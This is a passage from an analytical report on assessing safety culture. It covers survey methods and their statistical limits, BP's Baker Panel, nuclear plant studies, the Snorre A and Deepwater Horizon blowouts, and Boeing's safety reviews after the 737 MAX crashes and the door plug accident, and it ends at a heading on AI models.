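APRA approved ANZ's repair plan on November 7, 2025. Later that month, ANZ (2025) published its analysis of the root causes and a first report from Promontory, the firm that had also reviewed Commonwealth Bank's progress. ANZ has a web page, *Our commitment to uplifting non-financial risk*, for copies or summaries of Promontory's progress reports, so outsiders can follow the repairs.

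## Safety culture surveys at refineries, oil rigs and nuclear plants

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to collect evidence about culture, and their results are the easiest to turn into a number. Hazardous industries use them heavily and also keep records of explosions, blowouts and emergency shutdowns, so researchers can check whether sites with good scores are safer. The evidence is mixed. American nuclear plants with better scores performed somewhat better, but two oil installations received favorable assessments before they lost control of a well.

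### The Baker Panel

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to have outsiders examine the safety culture at its five American refineries. BP appointed a panel of 11 under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, included chemical engineers, a union safety official and a former director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the agency called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible, and acknowledged that BP had funded it.

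The panel focused on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Personal safety is about preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control, but a plant can have few of these injuries and still be at high risk of an explosion.

The panel found no existing questionnaire that suited its purpose, so it wrote one with 65 statements in six categories: reporting, commitment to safety, supervision, procedures and equipment, workers' power to act, and training. Other questionnaires cover similar topics. Lloyd's Register's *Yacht safety culture and wellbeing survey*, for example, has nine categories, from management commitment to wellbeing.

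For each statement, people chose "agree", "tend to agree", "tend to disagree", "disagree" or a question mark, which meant they did not know or had no opinion. Some statements described good conditions, such as adequate training on hazards, and others described bad ones, such as workers not bothering to report near misses. Mixing the two is sensible because some people agree with any statement they are given, which would make the culture look better than it is if every statement were positive.

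The survey ran for two weeks in May 2006. It was anonymous, and the panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) answered.

Nobody had used the questionnaire before, so the panel could not tell whether BP's refineries scored better or worse than other companies', or whether they were improving. (APRA can compare firms because it surveys many of them.) The panel also had to set its own thresholds. It thought a statement deserved more attention from management once about 20% of a group answered it negatively, and particular attention above 25%. A 75% approval rate may be acceptable for a question about whether employees like their boss, but the panel applied a stricter standard to whether they could raise a hazard.

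### Refineries and ranks

Answers differed widely between refineries. At Cherry Point, in Washington State, 95% of employees in the jobs closest to the hazards agreed that the culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns. The figure was 72% at Texas City and 67% at Toledo, Ohio.

Within a refinery, managers' and operators' answers could differ even more. The table shows the share of each group at Toledo that disagreed, or tended to disagree, with five favorable statements.

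| Statement | Operators | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|
| Management gives process safety a high priority through actions, not just slogans | 54% | 12% |
| Operational pressures do not lead to cutting corners on process safety | 49% | 14% |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety improvement | 45% | 19% |
| I can influence process safety policies | 39% | 12% |
| I am satisfied with the reporting system | 38% | 7% |

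Averaging the two groups' answers would have concealed their disagreement, and surveying only managers would have made the Toledo refinery look fairly healthy. Just over half of the operators also believed they could not challenge management's decisions on process safety without suffering for it.

Toledo's managers knew what the hourly workers thought about maintenance but told interviewers that the workers were wrong and that the maintenance budget had kept growing since 2002. An auditor can't settle that kind of dispute with a questionnaire and needs to check the budget and work orders and inspect the equipment.

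The Baker Panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people. Nobody from BP's management or the union sat in on the interviews with hourly workers, although BP's lawyers attended those with senior refinery managers. The interviews produced largely the same ranking of the refineries as the survey, but they also provided details that no rating scale would have revealed. At Texas City, for instance, hourly workers gave examples of supervisors taking computer-based training tests for their workers.

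Technical consultants also spent two weeks at each of four refineries, comparing practice with regulations, industry guidance and BP's own rules. (At Texas City, the panel relied mainly on another firm's audit.) At Whiting, Indiana, they examined a tower's rupture disks, which are thin plates that burst when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, letting the pressure escape through a relief valve. Pressure trapped between the disk and the valve can stop the disk from bursting when it should. The consultants found trapped pressure, then learned that operators had recorded it in their quarterly logs for two years, at seven of the eight devices. Two months later, 87% of the Whiting employees surveyed agreed that their refinery encouraged people to raise concerns.

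Cherry Point had the best survey scores, but the consultants found that the refinery had stretched the time between relief valve tests beyond what its own procedure allowed. A BP audit had already raised concerns about overdue inspections there in 2002. Some managers quickly rejected the consultants' conclusion, which the panel took as a sign of overconfidence. The survey was a fair guide to which refineries had the worst relations between workers and managers, but it would have misled an auditor deciding where to inspect relief valves first.

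### From individual answers to a site's score

Researchers usually turn each survey answer into a number, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" and 7 for "strongly agree", and average the numbers for each site. Because culture is by definition shared, they also have to check whether people at the same site give similar answers.

Suppose the pump maker's ten testers all answer 4 on a five-point scale, while in the packing team five people answer 5 and five answer 3. Both teams average 4, but only the testers agree with each other. An auditor should find out what separates the two halves of the packing team, which might be their shift or their supervisor.

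The differences between sites must also be larger than chance would produce. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) checked this in a survey of 63 American nuclear sites, reported in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. For the overall score, the ratio of the variation between sites to the variation among colleagues at the same site was 3.7. It would have been about 1 if the site made no difference.

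That result passes the statistical test easily, but with about 46 respondents per site, a ratio of 3.7 means that the site where people worked accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their answers. The rest was among colleagues at the same site. Averaging removes much of this variation, so the site averages had a reliability of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, just above the customary minimum of 0.70. For the questions about willingness to raise concerns, the published ratio implies a reliability of only about 0.5. A board that wants to know at which sites employees are afraid to raise concerns would need more respondents per site than this survey had.

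### People who do not answer

Suppose 60% of a company's employees reply to a survey, and 80% of those say they can raise concerns. Those who said yes make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the workforce, 12% said no, and 40% did not reply. The true share of employees who can raise concerns could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those who did not reply can, to 88%, if all of them can.

The lower limit is the response rate multiplied by the share of respondents who said yes, and the upper limit adds the share of employees who did not reply. The gap between the limits therefore equals the share who did not reply, 40 percentage points in this case, whatever the company's size. The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank achieved about the same response rate, so 60% is not unusually low.

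These limits are extreme, because employees who don't respond to a survey rarely all think alike. But the headline figure of 80% is correct only if they feel the same, on average, as those who do respond. That is doubtful for this question, since people who are afraid to raise a concern may also be afraid to fill in the form.

The same calculation works for BP's refineries, assuming that the employees closest to the hazards replied at the same rate as everyone else at their site. The true share who thought their refinery encouraged concerns then lies between 47% and 77% at Toledo, and between 71% and 96% at Cherry Point. Because these ranges overlap slightly, even a 28-point gap among respondents, with more than 70% replying at both refineries, does not strictly prove that Cherry Point was better. The order would reverse, however, only in the unlikely case that most non-respondents at Toledo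 thought their refinery encouraged concerns and most at Cherry Point did not.

An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by following up with a random sample of the people who did not reply, and by comparing response rates between teams. If 80% of a company replies but only 30% of one team does, that team deserves a visit whatever its scores are. Neither step corrects for dishonest replies, such as those from employees who tick "agree" because they fear the form is not anonymous.

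### The evidence from nuclear plants

American nuclear plants are a good place to test a survey because the regulator and the industry both keep detailed records on each plant. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, used a survey from the summer of 2010. It went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, which were 97% of those operating in the country. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers began with 110 statements, kept 60, and grouped them into nine themes, such as management commitment and training quality.

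They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A negative correlation here supports the survey's validity, because it means that plants with higher scores had fewer problems. The table shows seven of the measures. An asterisk marks a correlation too weak to rule out chance by the usual test.

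| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Human errors that led to an event | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Allegations made to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23* | −0.30 |
| Industrial accidents to staff | 0.01* | −0.25* |

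Over all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score passed the test, when chance alone would produce about one. The link is probably real, but it is modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the −0.27 for shutdowns in 2011 means that the scores and shutdowns shared about 7% of their variation. Using the scores to guess which plants would have more shutdowns than usual the next year would give the right answer a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Because there were only 63 plants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.5.

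It is also unclear what caused what. Staff answered in the middle of 2010, so problems at a plant earlier that year may have lowered its scores. The 2011 figures avoid that issue, but a plant with problems in 2010 probably still had them a year later, and the analysis did not adjust for this. Old equipment or an owner who spends too little could both make staff unhappy and cause reactor shutdowns. Some of the measures are also not fully independent of the survey. Many of the allegations, for example, come from the same workforce that filled in the questionnaire. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plant.

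Some questions were much more useful than others. Statements about the respondent's own responsibility for raising nuclear safety concerns averaged 6.54 out of 7, since almost everyone claims to be responsible, and were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Statements about whether people at the plant question things and promptly report problems were more useful, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 with allegations to the regulator in the two years. A questionnaire should therefore ask people what their colleagues do.

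Accidents to staff were the only measure without a clear link to the overall score in either year. This is one more reason to avoid BP's earlier practice of judging process safety by injury rates.

Morrow and colleagues also summarize three meta-analyses, published between 2006 and 2010, that pooled earlier studies from many industries. Safety climate had average correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries, close to the nuclear results. The correlations with safe behavior were stronger, from 0.43 to 0.61, but employees rated both the safety climate and their own behavior.

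One of these meta-analyses, by Clarke, offers some evidence that low scores are not merely a result of accidents. The link between safety climate and accidents was stronger in the six studies that measured climate first than in the 25 that looked back at past accidents. But in a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, a group's safety behavior predicted its accidents in the following year, while its safety climate did not. If that holds generally, an auditor who can measure behavior directly should give it more weight than the survey. A later comparison by EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, found significant correlations between survey answers and performance, but it covered only one contractor, which surveyed its staff in 2017 and 2020.

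The researchers studied smaller problems at nuclear plants instead of major accidents, which are far too rare for anyone to calculate a correlation. They assumed that the smaller problems are related to major accidents.

### Snorre A

A 2003 survey gave a favorable picture of the safety culture on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform off Norway then operated by Statoil (now Equinor). The following year, the platform nearly suffered a catastrophe. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey with two investigations of the incident to see how well the survey had predicted trouble.

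According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), Statoil lost control of a well during an operation to reuse its slot on the platform, and a cloud of gas surrounded the installation but did not catch fire. Most of the crew left by helicopter. Equinor Industriminne, a site about the company's history, records that 33 men and two women stayed behind to fight the blowout.

Investigators found extensive weaknesses, including in Statoil's management system. Wackers and Coeckelbergh attribute the incident to a culture of optimizing business performance that had spread to safety-critical work. The staff's survey answers a year earlier had not shown that the platform was close to disaster.

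The crew's behavior during the emergency shows how hard survey answers can be to interpret. They had followed procedure and shut off the main power, but they needed it to mix and pump the heavy drilling mud that would stop the flow of gas. They broke several safety regulations to restore power and eventually brought the well under control. On a questionnaire asking whether people on the platform always follow the rules, they would have scored poorly because of the violations that saved the platform. The survey may also have been right about the crew, who may well have trusted each other and known their jobs, and the main problem may have been how the company planned its wells.

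Antonsen wrote about the case in a 2009 article, "Safety culture assessment: a mission impossible?" A single platform can't settle whether safety culture can be assessed, but this case shows that a good survey result doesn't prove safety.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and the rig sank. About five weeks earlier, two inspectors from Lloyd's Register had been on board to review its safety culture.

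Transocean had commissioned the review after four fatal accidents. It covered four rigs and the company's offices in Houston, according to Energy Voice. On Deepwater Horizon, the inspectors spent five days holding focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites a New York Times article. Because the review used interviews as well as a questionnaire, its favorable verdict suggests that interviews can also miss safety problems.

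The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes the reviewers' verdict that the rig's safety culture was "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected the rig's managers to act on them if they could. But the reviewers added that workers felt they had little influence over anything that needed a decision from the division or head office.

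The official investigations were much harsher. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) blamed serious failures in Transocean's safety management and a poor safety culture throughout its fleet. The table compares the conclusions.

| Subject | Lloyd's Register's review | Official investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall culture | Relatively strong on the rig | Poor across the fleet (U.S. Coast Guard); too focused on personal safety to prevent major accidents (U.S. Chemical Safety Board) |
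| Maintenance | Workers thought that drilling took priority over planned maintenance | Poor maintenance and bypassed alarms and shutdown systems (U.S. Coast Guard) |
| Company policies on risk | Complex and inconsistently applied | Poor adherence to the company's own policies on major hazards (U.S. Chemical Safety Board) |

On maintenance and company policies, the reviewers had found much of what the investigators found later. The headline was the misleading part.

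Some of the review's other findings fit badly with its headline conclusion. Only about half of the workers felt safe from reprisal if they reported actions leading to a risky situation, according to the New York Times as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2010). The reviewers noticed that this seemed to contradict their appraisal of trust. Nearly everyone considered the company's program for recording safety observations counterproductive, and workers said they often entered false data in it. Across the four rigs, nearly 40% believed the company investigated past problems mainly to assign blame, Energy Voice reports. One worker wrote of being petrified of dropping anything because it could mean getting fired, even though a barrier kept people out of the area below.

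These answers may be compatible, since workers could have trusted their immediate supervisor and still feared what head office would do with a written report. In that case, "can people speak up?" combines two questions, one about talking to a supervisor and one about filing a report, and the reviewers let the more favorable answer shape their headline finding.

An inspection of the equipment gave a clearer result. The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) describes a separate assessment for Transocean that found at least 26 components and systems in bad or poor condition. Parts of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although the guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years. An auditor could have checked those dates without surveying workers.

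BP commissioned another assessment of its safety culture after the disaster. The assessor concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture", citing its policies, programs and efforts to learn from incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the assessment did not examine whether people had followed BP's risk management policies at Macondo. An auditor would make the same mistake by confirming that the pump maker has a testing procedure without opening the test log.

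### Why a good score can come before a disaster

One explanation is that people judge their workplace by what is normal there, as the pump maker's testers did, so their survey answers can't reveal dangers they have stopped noticing. Rick Porter, who ran Cherry Point before BP gave him a companywide process safety job, told the Baker Panel that the refineries had "gotten to the point where they could not see risk".

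Interviews about particular events, like DNB's, are more likely than questionnaires to reveal problems. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports differences between questionnaire and interview results in a 2010 assessment of the Norwegian rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. Interviews are not guaranteed to reveal problems either, as Deepwater Horizon showed.

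Another explanation is that the wrong people answer, or they answer about the wrong thing. A rig's crew can describe the rig, but engineers and budget holders on shore may make the decisions that endanger it. If people take "safety" to mean things like dropped tools and handrails, their answers will be accurate but only about those, which is why the Baker Panel wrote its statements about process safety. All of these surveys measure climate, which can be good even when a company's leaders have dangerous habits.

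The third explanation is that rare accidents are a poor test of any survey. Suppose five of 1,000 platforms will have a blowout in the coming year, and a survey gives bad scores to four of those five and to 10% of the other 995. About 104 platforms then have bad scores, and about 100 of them have no blowout. A platform with a bad score is still more than 30 times as likely to have a blowout as one with a good score, which is a strong reason to inspect it first. But managers of the 100 platforms will probably conclude that the survey is useless, and researchers will write about the one blowout on a platform with a good score.

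Snorre A and Deepwater Horizon could be misses of this kind by a useful method, or evidence that the method is worthless. Deciding between these would require the scores from the many platforms where nothing happened. Judging by the nuclear results, real surveys are much less accurate than the imaginary one, so they can sensibly be used to help decide where to look, but not to declare a site safe. Offshore researchers have designed their tools with this limit in mind. Lamar University's *NAS SC Toolkit Summary for Potential Industry Partners* combines a survey with worker interviews, site inspections and incident investigation results.

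### Warnings that did not lead to a repair

Defenders of these assessments can reply that companies had warnings and failed to act on them. Their best example is Texas City, where the Telos Consulting Group reported on the refinery's culture in January 2005, two months before the explosion. The plant manager's summary noted unclear responsibility for protecting people, concern about the condition of the equipment, and inadequate training. The refinery's business plan for that year listed among its key risks that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". Managers had started several programs to improve the culture, but the Baker Panel found them largely ineffective.

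An outsider could not have relied on even this as a prediction. Consultants had written in June 2004 that safety did not exist as a value at Toledo, which is at least as damning, but the explosion happened at Texas City. The assessments were right that both refineries were in bad shape. BP could not tell from them which refinery would have an accident first, but it had enough information to repair both.

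Inspectors collected the Deepwater Horizon workers' complaints in March 2010, but the summary report with the favorable verdict is dated July 2, more than ten weeks after the blowout. Transocean can hardly have ignored that report before the accident.

Transocean had earlier warnings. Time reports that British safety officials interviewed about 150 workers and managers on four of the company's North Sea rigs and gave it their findings in February 2010. Workers on more than one rig described bullying, harassment and intimidation by managers. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that oil and gas had flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig in the North Sea two months before the company received those findings, and that the Chemical Safety Board thought the incident held lessons for Macondo. An auditor on Deepwater Horizon in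 March 2010 could have asked the drilling crew what they had heard about that incident.

The reply is harder to make for Snorre A, where the survey was favorable but had failed to detect problems. Acting on a warning does not always help, either. The Norwegian rail administration put a lot of effort into improvements after its 2010 assessment, but when Rolfsen reviewed a 2011 follow-up study, the improvements appeared to have the same organizational weaknesses they were supposed to fix.

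## Schedule pressure and safety culture at Boeing

Boeing, too, made a long list of improvements after a disaster and then came close to another one. In 2018 and 2019, two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, as Koenig reports in *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report accusing rank and file* (2024). On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, and eight people suffered minor injuries. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, reports in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that Boeing's workers had removed the plug's four bolts in the factory and nobody had put them back.

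Boeing resembles an AI company with a release date more than a bank or an oil rig does. It employs skilled safety staff and says that safety comes first, but it has airlines waiting for their airplanes.

### The panel that Congress required

In a 2020 law, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The panel started work in March 2023 and reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in February 2024. Congress asked the panel how well Boeing's processes fostered a safety culture, whether Boeing had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities", and whether the company could make sound decisions in the certification work it does on the FAA's behalf. The panel did not have to investigate particular accidents.

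The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers, along with two independent engineers and a lawyer. Several had a stake in the outcome. One managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing, and another was president of the machinists' union at Boeing's factories near Seattle. Javier de Luis, an aeronautics lecturer at MIT, had lost his sister in the 2019 crash, according to Sen. Cantwell's office. These members' interests at least differed, which is less likely when a company picks its own panel.

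The panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The interviewees included FAA staff and Boeing employees at every level, from line workers to a board member. Separate teams handled the documents, surveys and interviews, and met to compare results. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

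The evidence has some weaknesses. The panel did not run its own survey and relied on surveys by Boeing and two unions. It reports what "many" or "some" employees thought, so readers can't tell how common a fear was. Boeing's lawyers briefed some of the employees before their interviews, which may have made them less critical.

The panel judged Boeing against the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization and five components of safety culture from the psychologist James Reason. In a reporting culture, people report problems, and in a just culture, they can admit honest mistakes without punishment. The other three are flexible, learning and informed cultures. Reason believed that a company could build a safety culture by creating and combining these components, which is close to the view that Kroll and colleagues reject. Boeing is a useful test of this idea because it had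 adopted the same five components. It had a policy, a training course and a reporting portal, but the panel found no objective evidence of the commitment to safety that Boeing described.

### What executives said and what employees saw

The panel's best-known finding is a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's chairman had told shareholders that safety "remains paramount". Many employees did not know about Boeing's safety culture program, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted that its safety initiatives would last.

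Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an employee who can't explain "just culture" may still be careful and honest. The panel acknowledged that some people who struggled with the terms could describe daily activities that matched them. Testing vocabulary mainly shows whether the training worked. The NTSB interviewed people on the 737 production line and found that most took "safety culture" to mean occupational safety. BP had similarly judged the safety of its refineries by injury rates.

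De Luis described the disconnect more sharply when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2024. He said employees hear that safety is the top priority but see that this is true only while production milestones are met. People who spoke up got little feedback and could be penalized when the company set salaries. He said the panel had seen this at almost all levels and sites. But none of the panel's 27 written findings is about schedule pressure, so this part of the case rests on testimony and needs support from other evidence.

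In the panel's analysis of pay, product safety contributed 5 of the 116 points, or about 4%, in the company performance score for executives' 2022 annual bonuses. The board also considered safety when it judged executives individually, so the total weight may have been higher. For long-term awards, executives had to complete a course on the safety management system, Boeing's formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Boeing counted how many employees finished such courses but did not measure what they had learned.

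Boeing also changed its safety policy while the panel was working. Until August 2023 the policy included the words "we make safety our top priority", and afterwards "safety is our foundation". Under the old wording, safety had to come before a delivery date when the two conflicted. The new wording is harder to audit because it is unclear what it requires in such a conflict.

### Speak-up channels

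In 2019, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports. The FAA panel found that employees did not trust its anonymity, were confused about which of several reporting systems to use, and preferred to tell their manager. A manager who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's report.

Reporting a concern to a manager can work well, and most of the production staff the NTSB interviewed were comfortable doing so. But the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Since most concerns went to managers, a board that counted only Speak Up reports would have missed most of them. An auditor could ask a sample of managers for the last three concerns they heard, then look for each one in the company's records.

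The portal did receive some useful warnings. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees filed 35 reports about the procedure for removing parts, the procedure that failed in the door plug case. Ten were still under investigation at the end of that period.

### Certifiers on the company's payroll

The FAA authorizes more than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on its behalf. In that role they must act independently of Boeing, although Boeing pays them. A unit member who refuses to approve a design may delay a program that matters a great deal to their colleagues.

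After the crashes, Boeing separated the management of these employees from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it added an ombudsperson. The FAA panel found that the new structure reduced the opportunities for retaliation but some remained, particularly when the company set salaries or ranked people for furloughs. Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently after they raised concerns about interference, or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Company supervisors with power over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work.

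Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove in a single case, because a small raise or a transfer can have many causes. With 1,000 people, however, an auditor can check whether unit members who ruled against the company later received smaller raises, worse furlough rankings or more transfers than similar colleagues who had not. Such a pattern would be much stronger evidence than any individual complaint. The auditor would need to adjust for seniority and type of work, since the most experienced people may get the most contentious cases.

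Protection against interference also made some unit members and other engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument could look like undue pressure. Complaints of interference could therefore fall simply because people had stopped discussing compliance.

### Procedural and cultural gaps

The panel examined both the documents and the people who were supposed to use them, so it could compare the two. It did not publish a formal test for distinguishing a missing procedure from a cultural problem, but the table gives five examples of such comparisons.

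| Subject | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Boeing's procedures reflected the international and FAA frameworks | Many employees did not know its purpose |
| Supervision of certification engineers | Engineers had new supervisors | Some still reported to their old ones |
| Speak Up | Boeing preferred employees to report this way | Employees distrusted it and went to managers |
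| Business decisions that affect safety | Boeing had no detailed procedure for identifying them | Boeing assessed some of them |
| Pilots' concerns about flight safety | No document ensured a proper response | Pilots' influence depended on who held the executive posts |

Boeing could at least formally close the gaps on business decisions and pilots' concerns by writing a procedure. Writing another one would not solve the problem with Speak Up, because employees already had that channel and chose not to use it.

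A difference between written policy and practice does not always indicate a cultural problem, though. The certification engineers may have kept their old supervisors because Boeing had not finished the reorganization, and its written procedures still described the old structure. Employees may have misunderstood the safety management system because its documents were complicated and kept changing. Boeing replaced one manual with a new version and described the revision only as "Major Rewrite".

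The panel also asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to protect the certifiers' judgment were working. Boeing produced none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures. Commonwealth Bank's board had similarly never asked how often it penalized people for risk failures.

### Nineteen days in September

The records of the Alaska Airlines airplane show in more detail what can happen when a production line keeps moving. Boeing assembles a 737 in ten positions, called flow days, each with its own planned work. A job left unfinished at its position becomes "traveled work" and follows the airplane down the line. The NTSB reconstructed the following events from production records, messages, photographs and interviews.

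| September 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Boeing finds five faulty rivets next to the door plug. It installs insulation the same day, although the inspection that should come first is still open |
| 6 | A contractor for Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, records that the rivets have been replaced. A Boeing inspector finds them "just painted over" |
| 8–11 | Spirit declares the rivets acceptable, and Boeing rejects them again |
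| 14–17 | Boeing escalates the problem twice, up to director level, and the airplane reaches the last position |
| 18 | Somebody opens the plug to give Spirit access and does not create the required removal record |
| 19 | Somebody closes the plug in the early evening, without its bolts, when no door specialists are on duty |
| 20 | An inspector signs off the original inspection plan from the paperwork, without looking at the airplane |

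Spirit's contractor later said he had confused the airplane with another. Boeing's managers paid attention to the rivets, and an entry from September 17 includes a reminder to write a removal record before removing anything. That record would have triggered a quality inspection of the closed plug. Without it, the inspector had no indication that anyone had touched the bolts.

These records prove that Boeing let an airplane move through the factory with an unresolved defect and that workers did some jobs out of sequence, but not that anyone skipped the removal record to save time. Several production workers mentioned pressure to the NTSB, but most did not consider it undue, and nobody reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

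Inexperience is a strong competing explanation. Boeing cut 737 production from about 52 airplanes a month before 2018 to fewer than 10 at the low point of the pandemic, then raised it to between 30 and 38. It hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. An executive estimated that the share of 737 workers with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% in a decade. The most experienced member of the 24-person door team was on leave when somebody opened the plug, and none of the door staff on duty had ever opened one. But the two explanations overlap, because Boeing chose to raise production with a less experienced workforce and did not assess the risks.

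### Tracing schedule pressure in records

To separate schedule pressure from inexperience, an auditor needs more than one airplane. Several measures are available from a manufacturer's files:

- unfinished jobs per airplane when it leaves the factory
- steps that workers completed out of sequence
- waivers and other exceptions that let an airplane move on, and who approved them
- hours of overtime and rework
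- repairs that required someone to remove a part but have no matching removal record

The auditor should then plot each measure against delivery dates. If exceptions and missing records increase in the last weeks of each quarter and fall afterwards, the schedule is the likely cause. If they are equally common all year but concentrated among new employees, inadequate training is a better explanation. The auditor should interpret overtime with particular care, because a company may add hours so that employees don't have to skip required work.

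The last measure on the list matters because counting records can't reveal a missing one. Boeing searched its system and found 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had documented opening or removing a door plug, each with the proper paperwork. The search could not find undocumented openings, so it doesn't show that workers always completed the paperwork. To find missing records, an auditor has to start from the repair orders and work out which repairs must have involved a removal.

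Boeing and the FAA had plenty of warning that the removal procedure was not working. It was over 50 pages long, and Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023 it featured in 16 compliance cases. Boeing voluntarily disclosed nine of these, including one in which a wing panel had come off in flight. Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about it between 2020 and 2023. The FAA accepted each corrective action, but the problems continued.

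In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at the factory and recorded 68 alleged violations. Nearly half concerned control of the manufacturing process, but none specifically mentioned the removal procedure. The NTSB found that the FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records could not identify repeated problems of this kind. Like Wells Fargo, the FAA had the relevant information in its files but did not combine it.

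### What Boeing changed

After the door plug accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and required a plan to fix its quality problems. The expert panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA cut this to 90 days. The plan Boeing delivered on May 30, 2024 had to address the findings of both the panel and a special FAA audit, according to an FAA statement published by the Department of Transportation. The FAA also said that Boeing's safety culture would have to change.

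Many of the changes address specific failures in the door plug case. Boeing revised the removal procedure and now lets only employees with additional training start a removal. New door team members must watch each identified task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Boeing also developed a plug with backup retention devices that workers must engage before they can install the sidewall, which is a more reliable safeguard than asking people to remember a form.

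The most important change for schedule pressure is the "move ready" rule. An airplane may not advance to the next position until workers have completed certain milestones, unless Boeing has assessed the safety risk and has a plan to reduce it. Every decision to move an airplane with critical work unfinished should therefore leave a record that an auditor can examine.

Boeing and the FAA also track six indicators: employee proficiency, rework caused by defects that reach final assembly, supplier shortages, total rework hours, unfinished jobs at rollout, and defects per inspected item. These are sensible measures of production, but none shows whether employees feel able to stop production. Some can also be manipulated. For example, if Boeing's inspector had believed the September 6 record, the painted rivets would have counted as a finished job.

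Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, gave the company's account to the Senate in April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Robert K. Ortberg*, Ortberg (2025) calls culture perhaps the biggest change under way. He says that leaders are spending more time listening to employees and that Boeing is aligning incentives with safety and quality. He also reports that employees had contributed more than 26,000 ideas for improvement and that airlines had noticed better quality. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senators Press Boeing CEO on Company’s Safety, Quality Improvements*, Ortberg describes a major effort to reduce defects from suppliers, the source of the faulty rivets.

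Two members of the NTSB gave Boeing some credit in 2025. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that Ortberg had improved safety but that Boeing needed to do more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Michael Graham, another member, wrote in a statement attached to the board's report that Boeing was clearly working to improve safety culture across its commercial airplane business.

Neither opinion is a measurement of the culture. The NTSB had prepared a survey of Boeing's workforce for October 2024, but the machinists went on strike about two weeks before the launch. The strike lasted seven weeks, and the NTSB dropped the survey because the answers would no longer have described the factory as it was in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture or determine whether there had been harmful pressure on the production line. In June 2025 it recommended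 that the FAA convene a new independent panel to review the culture. The ideas and customer feedback that Ortberg cites are encouraging, but the panel would need to find out what happens to an employee who delays a delivery.

### From airplanes to AI models

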